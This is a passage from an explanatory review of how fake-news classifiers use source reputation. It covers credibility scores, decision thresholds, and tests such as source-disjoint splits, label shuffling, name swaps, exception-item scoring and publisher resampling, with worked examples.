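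Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *CRED-1*, offer credibility scores for 2,672 websites, intended for browser extensions that warn people before they read a page. Google's database of fact-checks had claims associated with only 67 of these sites (2.5%), so a tool that relied on fact-checks alone would rarely have anything to show. Loth and colleagues recommend using the scores alongside checks of individual claims. They stress that a site missing from the list isn't necessarily reliable, because the list was designed to cover sites with known problems.

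The scores still need some care. Each one depends mainly on the site's category, with adjustments for popularity, age and fact-checks. A site in the "fake" category starts at 0, and the formula ignores fact-checks if there are none. But a site with one fact-checked claim gets 0.82 out of 1 for fact-checks, which have a weight of 15%. One fact-check therefore raises a fake site's overall score by about 0.12, although it should presumably lower the score or leave it unchanged.

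Finding new unreliable websites also means judging sources. Reuben, Friedland and colleagues (2024) note in *Leveraging Exposure Networks for Detecting Fake News Sources* that nearly half of the fake-news sites from the 2016 American election were inactive by 2018, so any list goes out of date quickly. They used 1,505 rated sources, 293 of them fake, and tweets available to a panel of 16,442 American voters. Their models predicted a source's rating from the words of tweets that linked to it, the network of people who might have seen those tweets, or the age, party and other traits of that audience.

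They tested the models on randomly chosen sources and then on sources that had first appeared in the latest two weeks. The scores below measure how well a model ranks fake sources above others, where 1 is perfect:

| Information used | Random sources | Newly emerged sources |
|---|---|---|
| Text, as word counts | 0.766 | 0.623 |
| Text, as language-model vectors | 0.778 | 0.685 |
| Network | 0.692 | 0.726 |
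| Audience | 0.642 | 0.710 |
| Everything | 0.792 | 0.740 |

The text models did best on random sources but worst on new ones, probably because they relied on words tied to the news of the moment, such as "hillary" and "soros". The increases for the network and audience models are less certain, because this measure also depends on the share of sources that are fake, which may have differed between the tests.

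Such a model can help fact-checkers decide where to look. When Reuben and colleagues gathered ratings for the sources with the least certain predictions, their model did nearly as well with about a quarter of the ratings as with all of them (0.790 compared with 0.805). If the model flags a reliable site, a fact-checker loses some time, but the site need not be harmed.

The costs of mistakes determine how much certainty a decision requires. Let *A* be the cost of acting against a true claim and *B* the cost of leaving a false one alone. Acting makes sense if:

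P(false) > *A* / (*A* + *B*)

If removing a true claim is nine times as bad as leaving a false one up, a claim should be removed only when the probability that it is false exceeds 90%. The careless source's claim, at 83%, should therefore stay up. Sending a true claim to a fact-checker does far less harm than removing it, so a much lower probability would justify a check.

### Objections that better data could meet

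One objection is that new speakers have no record. Even a short record can still be useful if the estimate accounts for how short it is. If *k* of a speaker's *n* checked claims were false, a simple estimate of the speaker's error rate is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) derives this formula by assuming that every possible error rate is equally likely before any claims are checked. A speaker whose only checked claim was false gets an estimate of 67% rather than 100%, and a speaker with no record gets 50%.

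A starting estimate of 50% is harsh if most newcomers are more accurate than that. If there is data on other newcomers, the estimate can start from their average. For example, if they are wrong 20% of the time, one could treat each new speaker as having made ten earlier claims, two of them false. The estimate would then be 20% with no record, 27% after a single false claim, and 57% after 15 false claims out of 20.

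Another objection is that someone can hijack or imitate a trusted source. Sitaula and colleagues warn that new web addresses and invented author names can defeat a system based on past records. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, warns that people could exploit a model's reliance on news brands to make false content credible or to suppress content. Suppose that 20% of the shocking posts under a careful newspaper's name are fakes, all of them false, and that 10% of the genuine ones are false. The chance that such a post is false is then 0.8 × 10% + 20% = 28%, nearly three times the newspaper's own rate.

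Checking who really published a post would remove most imitations, although a hijacked account would still pass. Reuben and colleagues suggest that a source's network and audience are harder to fake than its text, but they did not test this against bots or coordinated manipulation.

Ratings may also have a political slant. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) found that when language models disagreed with NewsGuard, they tended to call right-leaning publishers unreliable and centrist and left-leaning ones reliable. This suggests a slant in the models relative to NewsGuard, not in NewsGuard's own ratings. *Brand-as-Memory* describes the ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check as contested and centred on the English-speaking world.

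Ashkinaze and colleagues defend the ratings by pointing out that different organisations broadly agree about the same websites, and they used a score that combines several sets of ratings. This agreement makes it unlikely that the ratings mostly reflect one organisation's preferences, but the organisations could still share a bias. A better test would be to check the accuracy of a random sample of articles from across the political spectrum, with the publishers' names hidden. If left-leaning and right-leaning publishers with the same rating were equally accurate, it would be hard to argue that the ratings are slanted, even if one side had more bad ratings.

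### When a bad source tells the truth

The hardest objection is that a system may suppress a true report because of who published it. In the example above, 17% of the careless source's suspicious-looking claims are true. More evidence about each claim would reduce such mistakes. Fact-checkers could also examine a random sample of the source's claims, including those the system had suppressed, so that the source's record could improve if its reporting did.

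Some unfairness would remain even with perfect records, because two people could make equally true statements in the same words and get different verdicts. Suppose that suspicious wording appears in 50% of false claims and 10% of true ones, whoever makes them. A classifier with correct probabilities and a 50% threshold would flag this wording from the careless source but not from the careful one. It would therefore flag 10% of the careless source's true claims and none of the careful source's, and it would miss every false claim the careful source makes.

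Whether it is fair to judge a claim by its source's reputation depends partly on the consequences. Few people would object to a fact-checker looking first at claims from someone who is often wrong. But a public verdict of "false" is an accusation about a particular statement, and the person who made the statement can reasonably expect evidence about it. Mujahid and colleagues warn that even ratings of whole publishers could unfairly stigmatise some of them.

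It also matters whether the reputation comes from the source's own conduct. A speaker with a poor record can improve it by making accurate claims, but a newcomer's starting estimate comes from other people's behaviour. Basing it on party or job would count the errors of others in the same group against an honest newcomer. Similarly, in Reuben and colleagues' best models, an older or more Republican audience predicted a fake source. That may help fact-checkers find unreliable websites, but an accurate publisher can't do much about the age of its readers.

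## How can you test whether a classifier relies on the source?

No single test can settle whether a classifier relies on the source, because each one misses something. The data is a sensible place to start, since a field that contains the label can make every later result meaningless. The tests that take more work involve retraining the model or checking articles by hand.

### 1. Check how each field was built and dated

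The researcher needs to know who filled in each field, when they did so, and whether a new item would have it too. A speaker's credit history fails this check if it counts verdicts issued after the claim.

It also helps to count the true and false items from each source. ISOT fails this check because all its real articles come from Reuters. How researchers gather posts can also tie a source to a label. Wu and Hooi found that the labels in Twitter16 were correlated with where the posts came from.

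Reading a sample of items beside their labels can expose other mistakes. Zhou and colleagues found a FakeNewsNet article that was labelled "unreliable" even though it paired celebrities' reactions to an attack in New York with their own tweets. The dataset's creators had used Google to find the articles that fact-checkers had rated, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that the search returned the wrong page.

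Dating the inputs takes more work. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) tried to date the web pages used as evidence in AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims. They found a trustworthy publication date for 40% of the evidence, and 19% of that evidence had appeared after the claim. They also used copies from a web archive. A copy made before the claim proves that the page existed by then, but a later copy doesn't show when the page first appeared.

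A language model judged 84.4% of the claims correctly with all the evidence and 78.2% with only the evidence known to predate the claim. Lu and Setiawan attribute 3.1 points of that gap to hindsight. The rest arose because little evidence remained after they excluded everything without a usable date.

The same method could work for a speaker's record. If the web archive has a copy of the speaker's PolitiFact page from before the claim, the tally on that copy includes only verdicts that a classifier could have used. A drop in accuracy after switching to these earlier tallies would suggest leakage. Even an earlier tally can still mislead if fact-checkers mostly examined the speaker's doubtful claims.

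### 2. Train a source-only baseline

The simplest source-only baseline is a lookup table that gives each source its most common label in the training data. A small classifier can also be trained on each of the other metadata fields alone, and on all of them together. The researcher compares these scores with the full model's score and with the score from always choosing the most common label overall.

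If a classifier given only the source scores close to the full model, the full model's accuracy is poor evidence that it judges content. On LIAR2, for example, a classifier given only the speaker's credibility history did nearly as well as one given every field except the fact-checkers' justification.

This metadata-only baseline doesn't show how the full model gets its answers. Two models can have the same accuracy for different reasons, and the source may be good evidence of whether a story is true. If the baseline scores low, the full model could still rely on the source, because the text may reveal more about the publisher than the metadata does.

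Other simple baselines can reveal shortcuts in the text. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example using TruthfulQA, a test in which language models choose between a correct answer and a common misconception. The study's classifier was given only six numbers for each answer, without the question. They measured negative words, whether the answer opened with one, hedging, length, average word length and variety of vocabulary.

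The classifier labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The highest score on one public TruthfulQA leaderboard in May 2026 was 66.9%, although that leaderboard tests whether models can answer the questions. Most of the classifier's success came from negative words, and without a count of them, its accuracy fell to 62.5%. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that negative words are somewhat relevant here, because the right response to a misconception is often "no".

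The researchers kept both answers to a question on the same side of each split, so the classifier was never trained on one and tested on the other. They also recommend AUC over accuracy. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so guessing at random scores 0.5. On two of the other datasets, accuracy looked high only because one label was much more common. On HaluEval QA, a test of whether models can spot made-up answers, the AUC was 0.973. The made-up answers averaged 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3.

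For news articles, similar baselines could use the article's length, its punctuation or the presence of a dateline. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024) used only the 40 most frequent words in each dataset. These words predicted the label suspiciously well in six collections of claims and six of longer texts.

### 3. Compare text, source and both on two kinds of split

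The researcher next trains three classifiers, one on the text, one on the source metadata and one on both. Testing each with a random split and a source-disjoint split gives six scores, and the pattern helps to narrow down the explanation:

| Result | Likely explanation | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone does much worse on new sources | The model recognises sources from their wording | New sources cover different topics |
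| Adding the source helps only on the random split | The model has memorised sources' labels | Familiar speakers' records are real evidence |
| Adding the source helps on both splits | A field such as party or job is useful for new sources | The field contains the answer |
| Adding the source helps on neither split | The source adds no information | The text already reveals the source |

In the source-disjoint split, the validation articles also need to come from sources that are not in the training data. Chandra and colleagues assigned 80% of their sources to training, 10% to validation and 10% to testing, and kept all of each source's articles in the same set. If validation articles come from the training publishers instead, the researcher will tend to choose whichever version of the model recognises those publishers best.

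Verma's results show that a classifier can score almost perfectly on validation articles that share the training data's topics and still do much worse on new topics. In the ISOT topic test, DistilBERT's F1 fell from 0.9995 on the validation articles to 0.259 on test articles about different topics. Much of that drop came from the smaller share of fake articles in the test data, but F1 was still only 0.689 with the original balance of fake and real articles.

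A researcher can make the split harder by separating whole groups of sources. Faye and colleagues designed a split in which the mainstream articles in the training set came from left-leaning publishers, and those in the validation and test sets came from right-leaning ones. This can show whether a model has mistaken one side's politics for reliability. An ordinary source-disjoint split may miss that mistake if both sides appear in the training data.

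### 4. Shuffle the publishers' labels

If a dataset gives each article its publisher's rating, a researcher can shuffle the ratings among the publishers and retrain the model on a random split, as Zhou and colleagues did with RoBERTa. A score well above chance means that the model can memorise publishers, but it doesn't prove that the model does so when trained on the real ratings.

The same shuffled labels should give chance-level accuracy on a source-disjoint split. If accuracy stays above chance over several shuffles, the code that separates the publishers probably has an error.

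Shuffling the labels of individual articles can catch programming errors, but it can't reveal whether a model memorises publishers, because it breaks the link between publisher and label. Verma did this with ISOT and got an AUC of 0.497, which is what a sound experiment should produce.

### 5. Swap the named source

A swap test works on any model that receives the source's name. Each item needs at least four versions: the original, one with a different source, one with no source, and an exact repeat of the original. The repeat measures how often the answer changes by chance. If a model changes its verdict on 8% of the repeats and 9% of the swaps, the name probably matters little, even if some individual changes look striking.

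Another comparison is to change an irrelevant detail, such as the speaker's star sign. If verdicts consistently shift towards "false" for certain names, and by more than they do with the repeats and irrelevant details, the name affects the verdict. This effect looks most like a shortcut when the text already contains enough evidence to settle the claim.

If a classifier uses several metadata fields, a researcher can shuffle the sources across the test items and measure how much accuracy falls. All the fields for a source have to move together, or the test will include impossible combinations, such as Barack Obama listed as a Republican.

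A swap test can't show whether a change in verdict was justified. It also doesn't change the text, so a model that identifies the New York Times by its use of "Mr." may give the same verdict whatever name appears above the article.

### 6. Probe the model and insert cues

A researcher can train a probe to identify the publisher from the model's internal representations, before and after fake-news training. If the probe is more accurate after training, and also more accurate than guesses based only on the predicted label, training probably made the publisher easier to identify, though the model may not use that information.

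A researcher can test whether a classifier relies on the source by adding a publisher's subscription notice to some copies of each article and a neutral sentence of similar length to others. If the notice changes many more predictions than the neutral sentence does, the model relies on that cue. A small effect is less informative, because the model may depend on subtler features of the publisher's style.

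The results of removing cues are harder to interpret. Lu and Setiawan replaced names in 2,554 AVeriTeC claims with placeholders and had the language model Qwen3-14B judge the claims from its own knowledge. Accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%, but the share of true claims the model labelled correctly fell from 42% to 13%. Without the names, the model labelled more claims false. Because about two-thirds of all the claims were false, its extra correct answers on false claims made up for most of its extra errors on true ones.

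Lu and Setiawan conclude that the names had helped the model recall how events turned out. A control model trained before the outcomes were known moved in the opposite direction, which supports this. However, the names were also part of what the model had to check. For example, nobody can tell whether an unnamed country has developed a vaccine against an unnamed disease. Hiding only the speaker or publisher would be a better test of reliance on the source.

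### 7. Score the exception items

The most direct test is to separately score the exception items, those whose truth goes against their source's record. A model that predicts only from that record gets them all wrong. The test requires article-level labels, so someone with only publisher ratings would have to check a sample of articles by hand. Each source's record should be calculated from the training data alone.

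A made-up example shows why overall accuracy isn't enough. Suppose a test set has 500 articles from careful publishers, 95% of them true, and 500 from careless publishers, 60% of them false. The source-only rule labels all articles from careful publishers true and all articles from careless publishers false. The content model ignores the publisher and correctly labels 75% of every type of article. The combined model uses Bayes' rule to adjust the content model's prediction for the publisher's record.

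| Type of article | Number | Source-only rule correct | Content model correct | Combined model correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful publisher, true | 475 | 475 | 356 | 475 |
| Careful publisher, false | 25 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Careless publisher, true | 200 | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Careless publisher, false | 300 | 300 | 225 | 225 |
| All articles | 1,000 | 775 | 750 | 850 |
| Exception items only | 225 | 0 | 169 | 150 |

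The source-only rule beats the content model on overall accuracy (77.5% to 75%) and AUC (0.81 to 0.75). But it gets all 225 exception items wrong, while the content model gets about 169 right. The rule also can't rank two articles from the same publisher, because it gives them the same score.

Researchers should therefore report accuracy within each source separately for true and false articles. Overall accuracy within a source can mislead, since the source-only rule classifies 95% of the careful publishers' articles correctly by labeling them all true. It gets 100% of the true articles right and 0% of the false ones, which averages 50%. The content model averages 75% for both groups of publishers.

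The combined model shows that a lower score on exception items isn't always a fault. A "false" verdict from the content model triples the odds that an article is false. For a careful publisher, the odds rise from 1:19 to 3:19, so the combined model still calls the article true. For a careless publisher, the odds start at 3:2, and the combined model follows the content model's verdict. The combined model misses every false article from a careful publisher, but it is the most accurate of the three overall.

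The score on exception items also needs to be compared with the score on ordinary items. A program that always predicted the opposite of a source's record would get all the exception items right and all the ordinary items wrong.

Another option is to balance the test set. Namjoo and colleagues removed the TruthfulQA questions whose answers were easiest to tell apart by their six features, which left 476 of the 790 questions and lowered the AUC from 0.715 to 0.528. The equivalent for sources is to keep equal numbers of true and false articles from each publisher. In the invented example, this could leave 50 articles from careful publishers and 400 from careless ones. The source-only rule would then score 50% and the content model 75%. The balanced set is good for comparing models, but it doesn't show how accurate they would be on the ordinary mixture of articles.

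### Reverse the correlation

Wan and colleagues reversed the correlation between a surface trait and the label, which is a more demanding test because it requires retraining. Let *e* be a trait of the text, such as 0 for a negative tone and 1 for a positive one, and let *y* be the label. One version works like this:

- The training and validation data contain only items with *e* = *y*.
- The test data contains only items with *e* ≠ *y*.

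If every item with a negative tone in the training data is true and every item with a positive tone is false, the test data has only negative items that are false and positive items that are true. A model that has learned to label items by tone will get every test item wrong. For comparison, Wan and colleagues trained a second model on a random sample of the same size, in which the trait didn't reliably predict the label.

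The results for DeBERTa varied widely:

| Trait and dataset | Test items | Accuracy after random training | Accuracy after reversed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone, rumours on Twitter (PHEME) | 29 | 89.7% | 31.0% |
| Predictable wording, celebrity news (GossipCop) | 43 | 79.1% | 25.6% |
| Topic, true and distorted statements (Streaming-Misinfo) | 45 | 48.9% | 71.1% |
| Writing style, tweets about COVID-19 conspiracies (COCO) | 2 | 50.0% | 100.0% |

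Accuracy far below 50% is good evidence of a shortcut, since random guesses would usually do better. But many of the test sets were tiny, and the apparent 50-point improvement on COCO comes from one tweet. Wan and colleagues also reported the best of five runs, so typical scores were probably lower.

They did not test sources, but their method should work for sources too. In the invented example, the researcher could hold out 100 of the exceptions, the articles that go against their publishers' records, as the test set. One model would train on 700 articles that match their publishers' records, and the other on 700 drawn at random from the remaining 900, including about 97 exceptions. If the first model did much worse than the second on the test, it would have learned to rely on the publisher when its training data contained no exceptions.

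That result wouldn't show how much an existing classifier relies on publishers, because real training data usually has some exceptions. A more realistic test would repeat the experiment with the record matching the label in, say, 70%, 80% and 90% of the training articles.

Wan and colleagues also used a language model to rewrite texts so that the same item could appear with different traits. When they reversed the link between a text's label and its formal or informal tone, DeBERTa's average accuracy across 16 datasets fell from 80.2% to 6.7%. The accuracy of two language models with no training on the task barely changed, but it was only 53.9% and 58.8% without rewriting.

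A similar experiment could rewrite articles in different publishers' house styles, but only if the language model can imitate those styles. In the earlier experiment, human judges could easily tell the formal versions from the informal ones, but they could hardly tell the versions apart when the model was told to write as an older or younger person, or as a man or a woman. A small drop in the classifier's accuracy might therefore mean only that the rewritten articles didn't match the intended publisher's style.

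### Test on another dataset

Testing on another dataset can reveal shortcuts that nobody thought to look for. Dell'Oglio and colleagues trained models on each of ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. DeBERTa's median F1 was 0.865 when the training and test articles came from the same dataset and 0.535 when they came from different ones. Logistic regression's median fell from 0.765 to 0.520, so DeBERTa's lead shrank from 0.100 to 0.015.

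The contrast was largest for ISOT. DeBERTa scored 1.0 on ISOT itself, but after training on all of ISOT it averaged only about 0.47 on the other datasets. Training on nine datasets and testing on the tenth gave a median of 0.60, so more varied data helped a little.

A drop in performance between datasets can't be attributed to the source alone, because much else changes too, sometimes including what the labels mean. Two of the ten datasets label satire as real, so if a model had correctly learned from another dataset to call satire fake, its answers on satire in these two would be scored as errors.

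Good results on a second dataset are more informative if the researcher first removes any publishers that appear in both.

Qwen3-32B, a language model that was not fine-tuned on any of these datasets, had a median F1 of 0.77 both within and between datasets. The two figures were bound to be similar because the model, its instructions and most of the test material stayed the same, though Dell’Oglio and colleagues describe the result as robustness. Comparing Qwen's 0.77 with DeBERTa's 0.535 on unfamiliar datasets is more useful, but may favour Qwen, whose original training data could have included some of the articles or their fact-checks.

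### Resample whole sources

Standard margins of error are too small for these tests, because a model's errors tend to cluster by publisher. A better method is to resample whole publishers. The researcher draws publishers at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score using all the articles from each draw. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores gives a more realistic range.

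For *K* publishers with *m* articles each, the standard error of an accuracy *p* is approximately:

√( *p*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ] / (*Km*) )

Here ρ is the correlation between the model being right about one article and being right about another from the same publisher. Suppose a model is 80% accurate on 20 publishers with 100 articles each, and ρ is 0.3. The formula gives a standard error of 5.0 percentage points, compared with 0.9 if the 2,000 articles were treated as independent.

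Verma's main result on ISOT had a 95% range of just 0.988 to 0.993 for F1, based on resampling individual articles. That range shows how much F1 might vary across new samples from the same collection. It doesn't show how the classifier would perform on a second reliable publisher, and resampling publishers wouldn't either, because Reuters is the only reliable publisher in ISOT.

Resampling the test set also doesn't show how the choice of training publishers affects the score. Researchers should therefore retrain the model on several source-disjoint splits and report every score along with the average. Zhou and colleagues' scores varied so much between splits that any one of them could have been badly misleading. To compare two models, it is best to use the same splits for both and look at the difference in scores on each split.

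Results can also vary with the model's random starting point. When Verma trained DistilBERT five times on the same ISOT articles, the model's average precision on new topics had a standard deviation of 5.7 points, although its scores on familiar topics barely varied.

If the range is too wide to be useful, more articles from the same publishers won't narrow it much. In the example with 20 publishers, collecting ten times as many articles from each would reduce the standard error only from 5.0 points to 4.9. Doubling the number of publishers would reduce it to 3.5.
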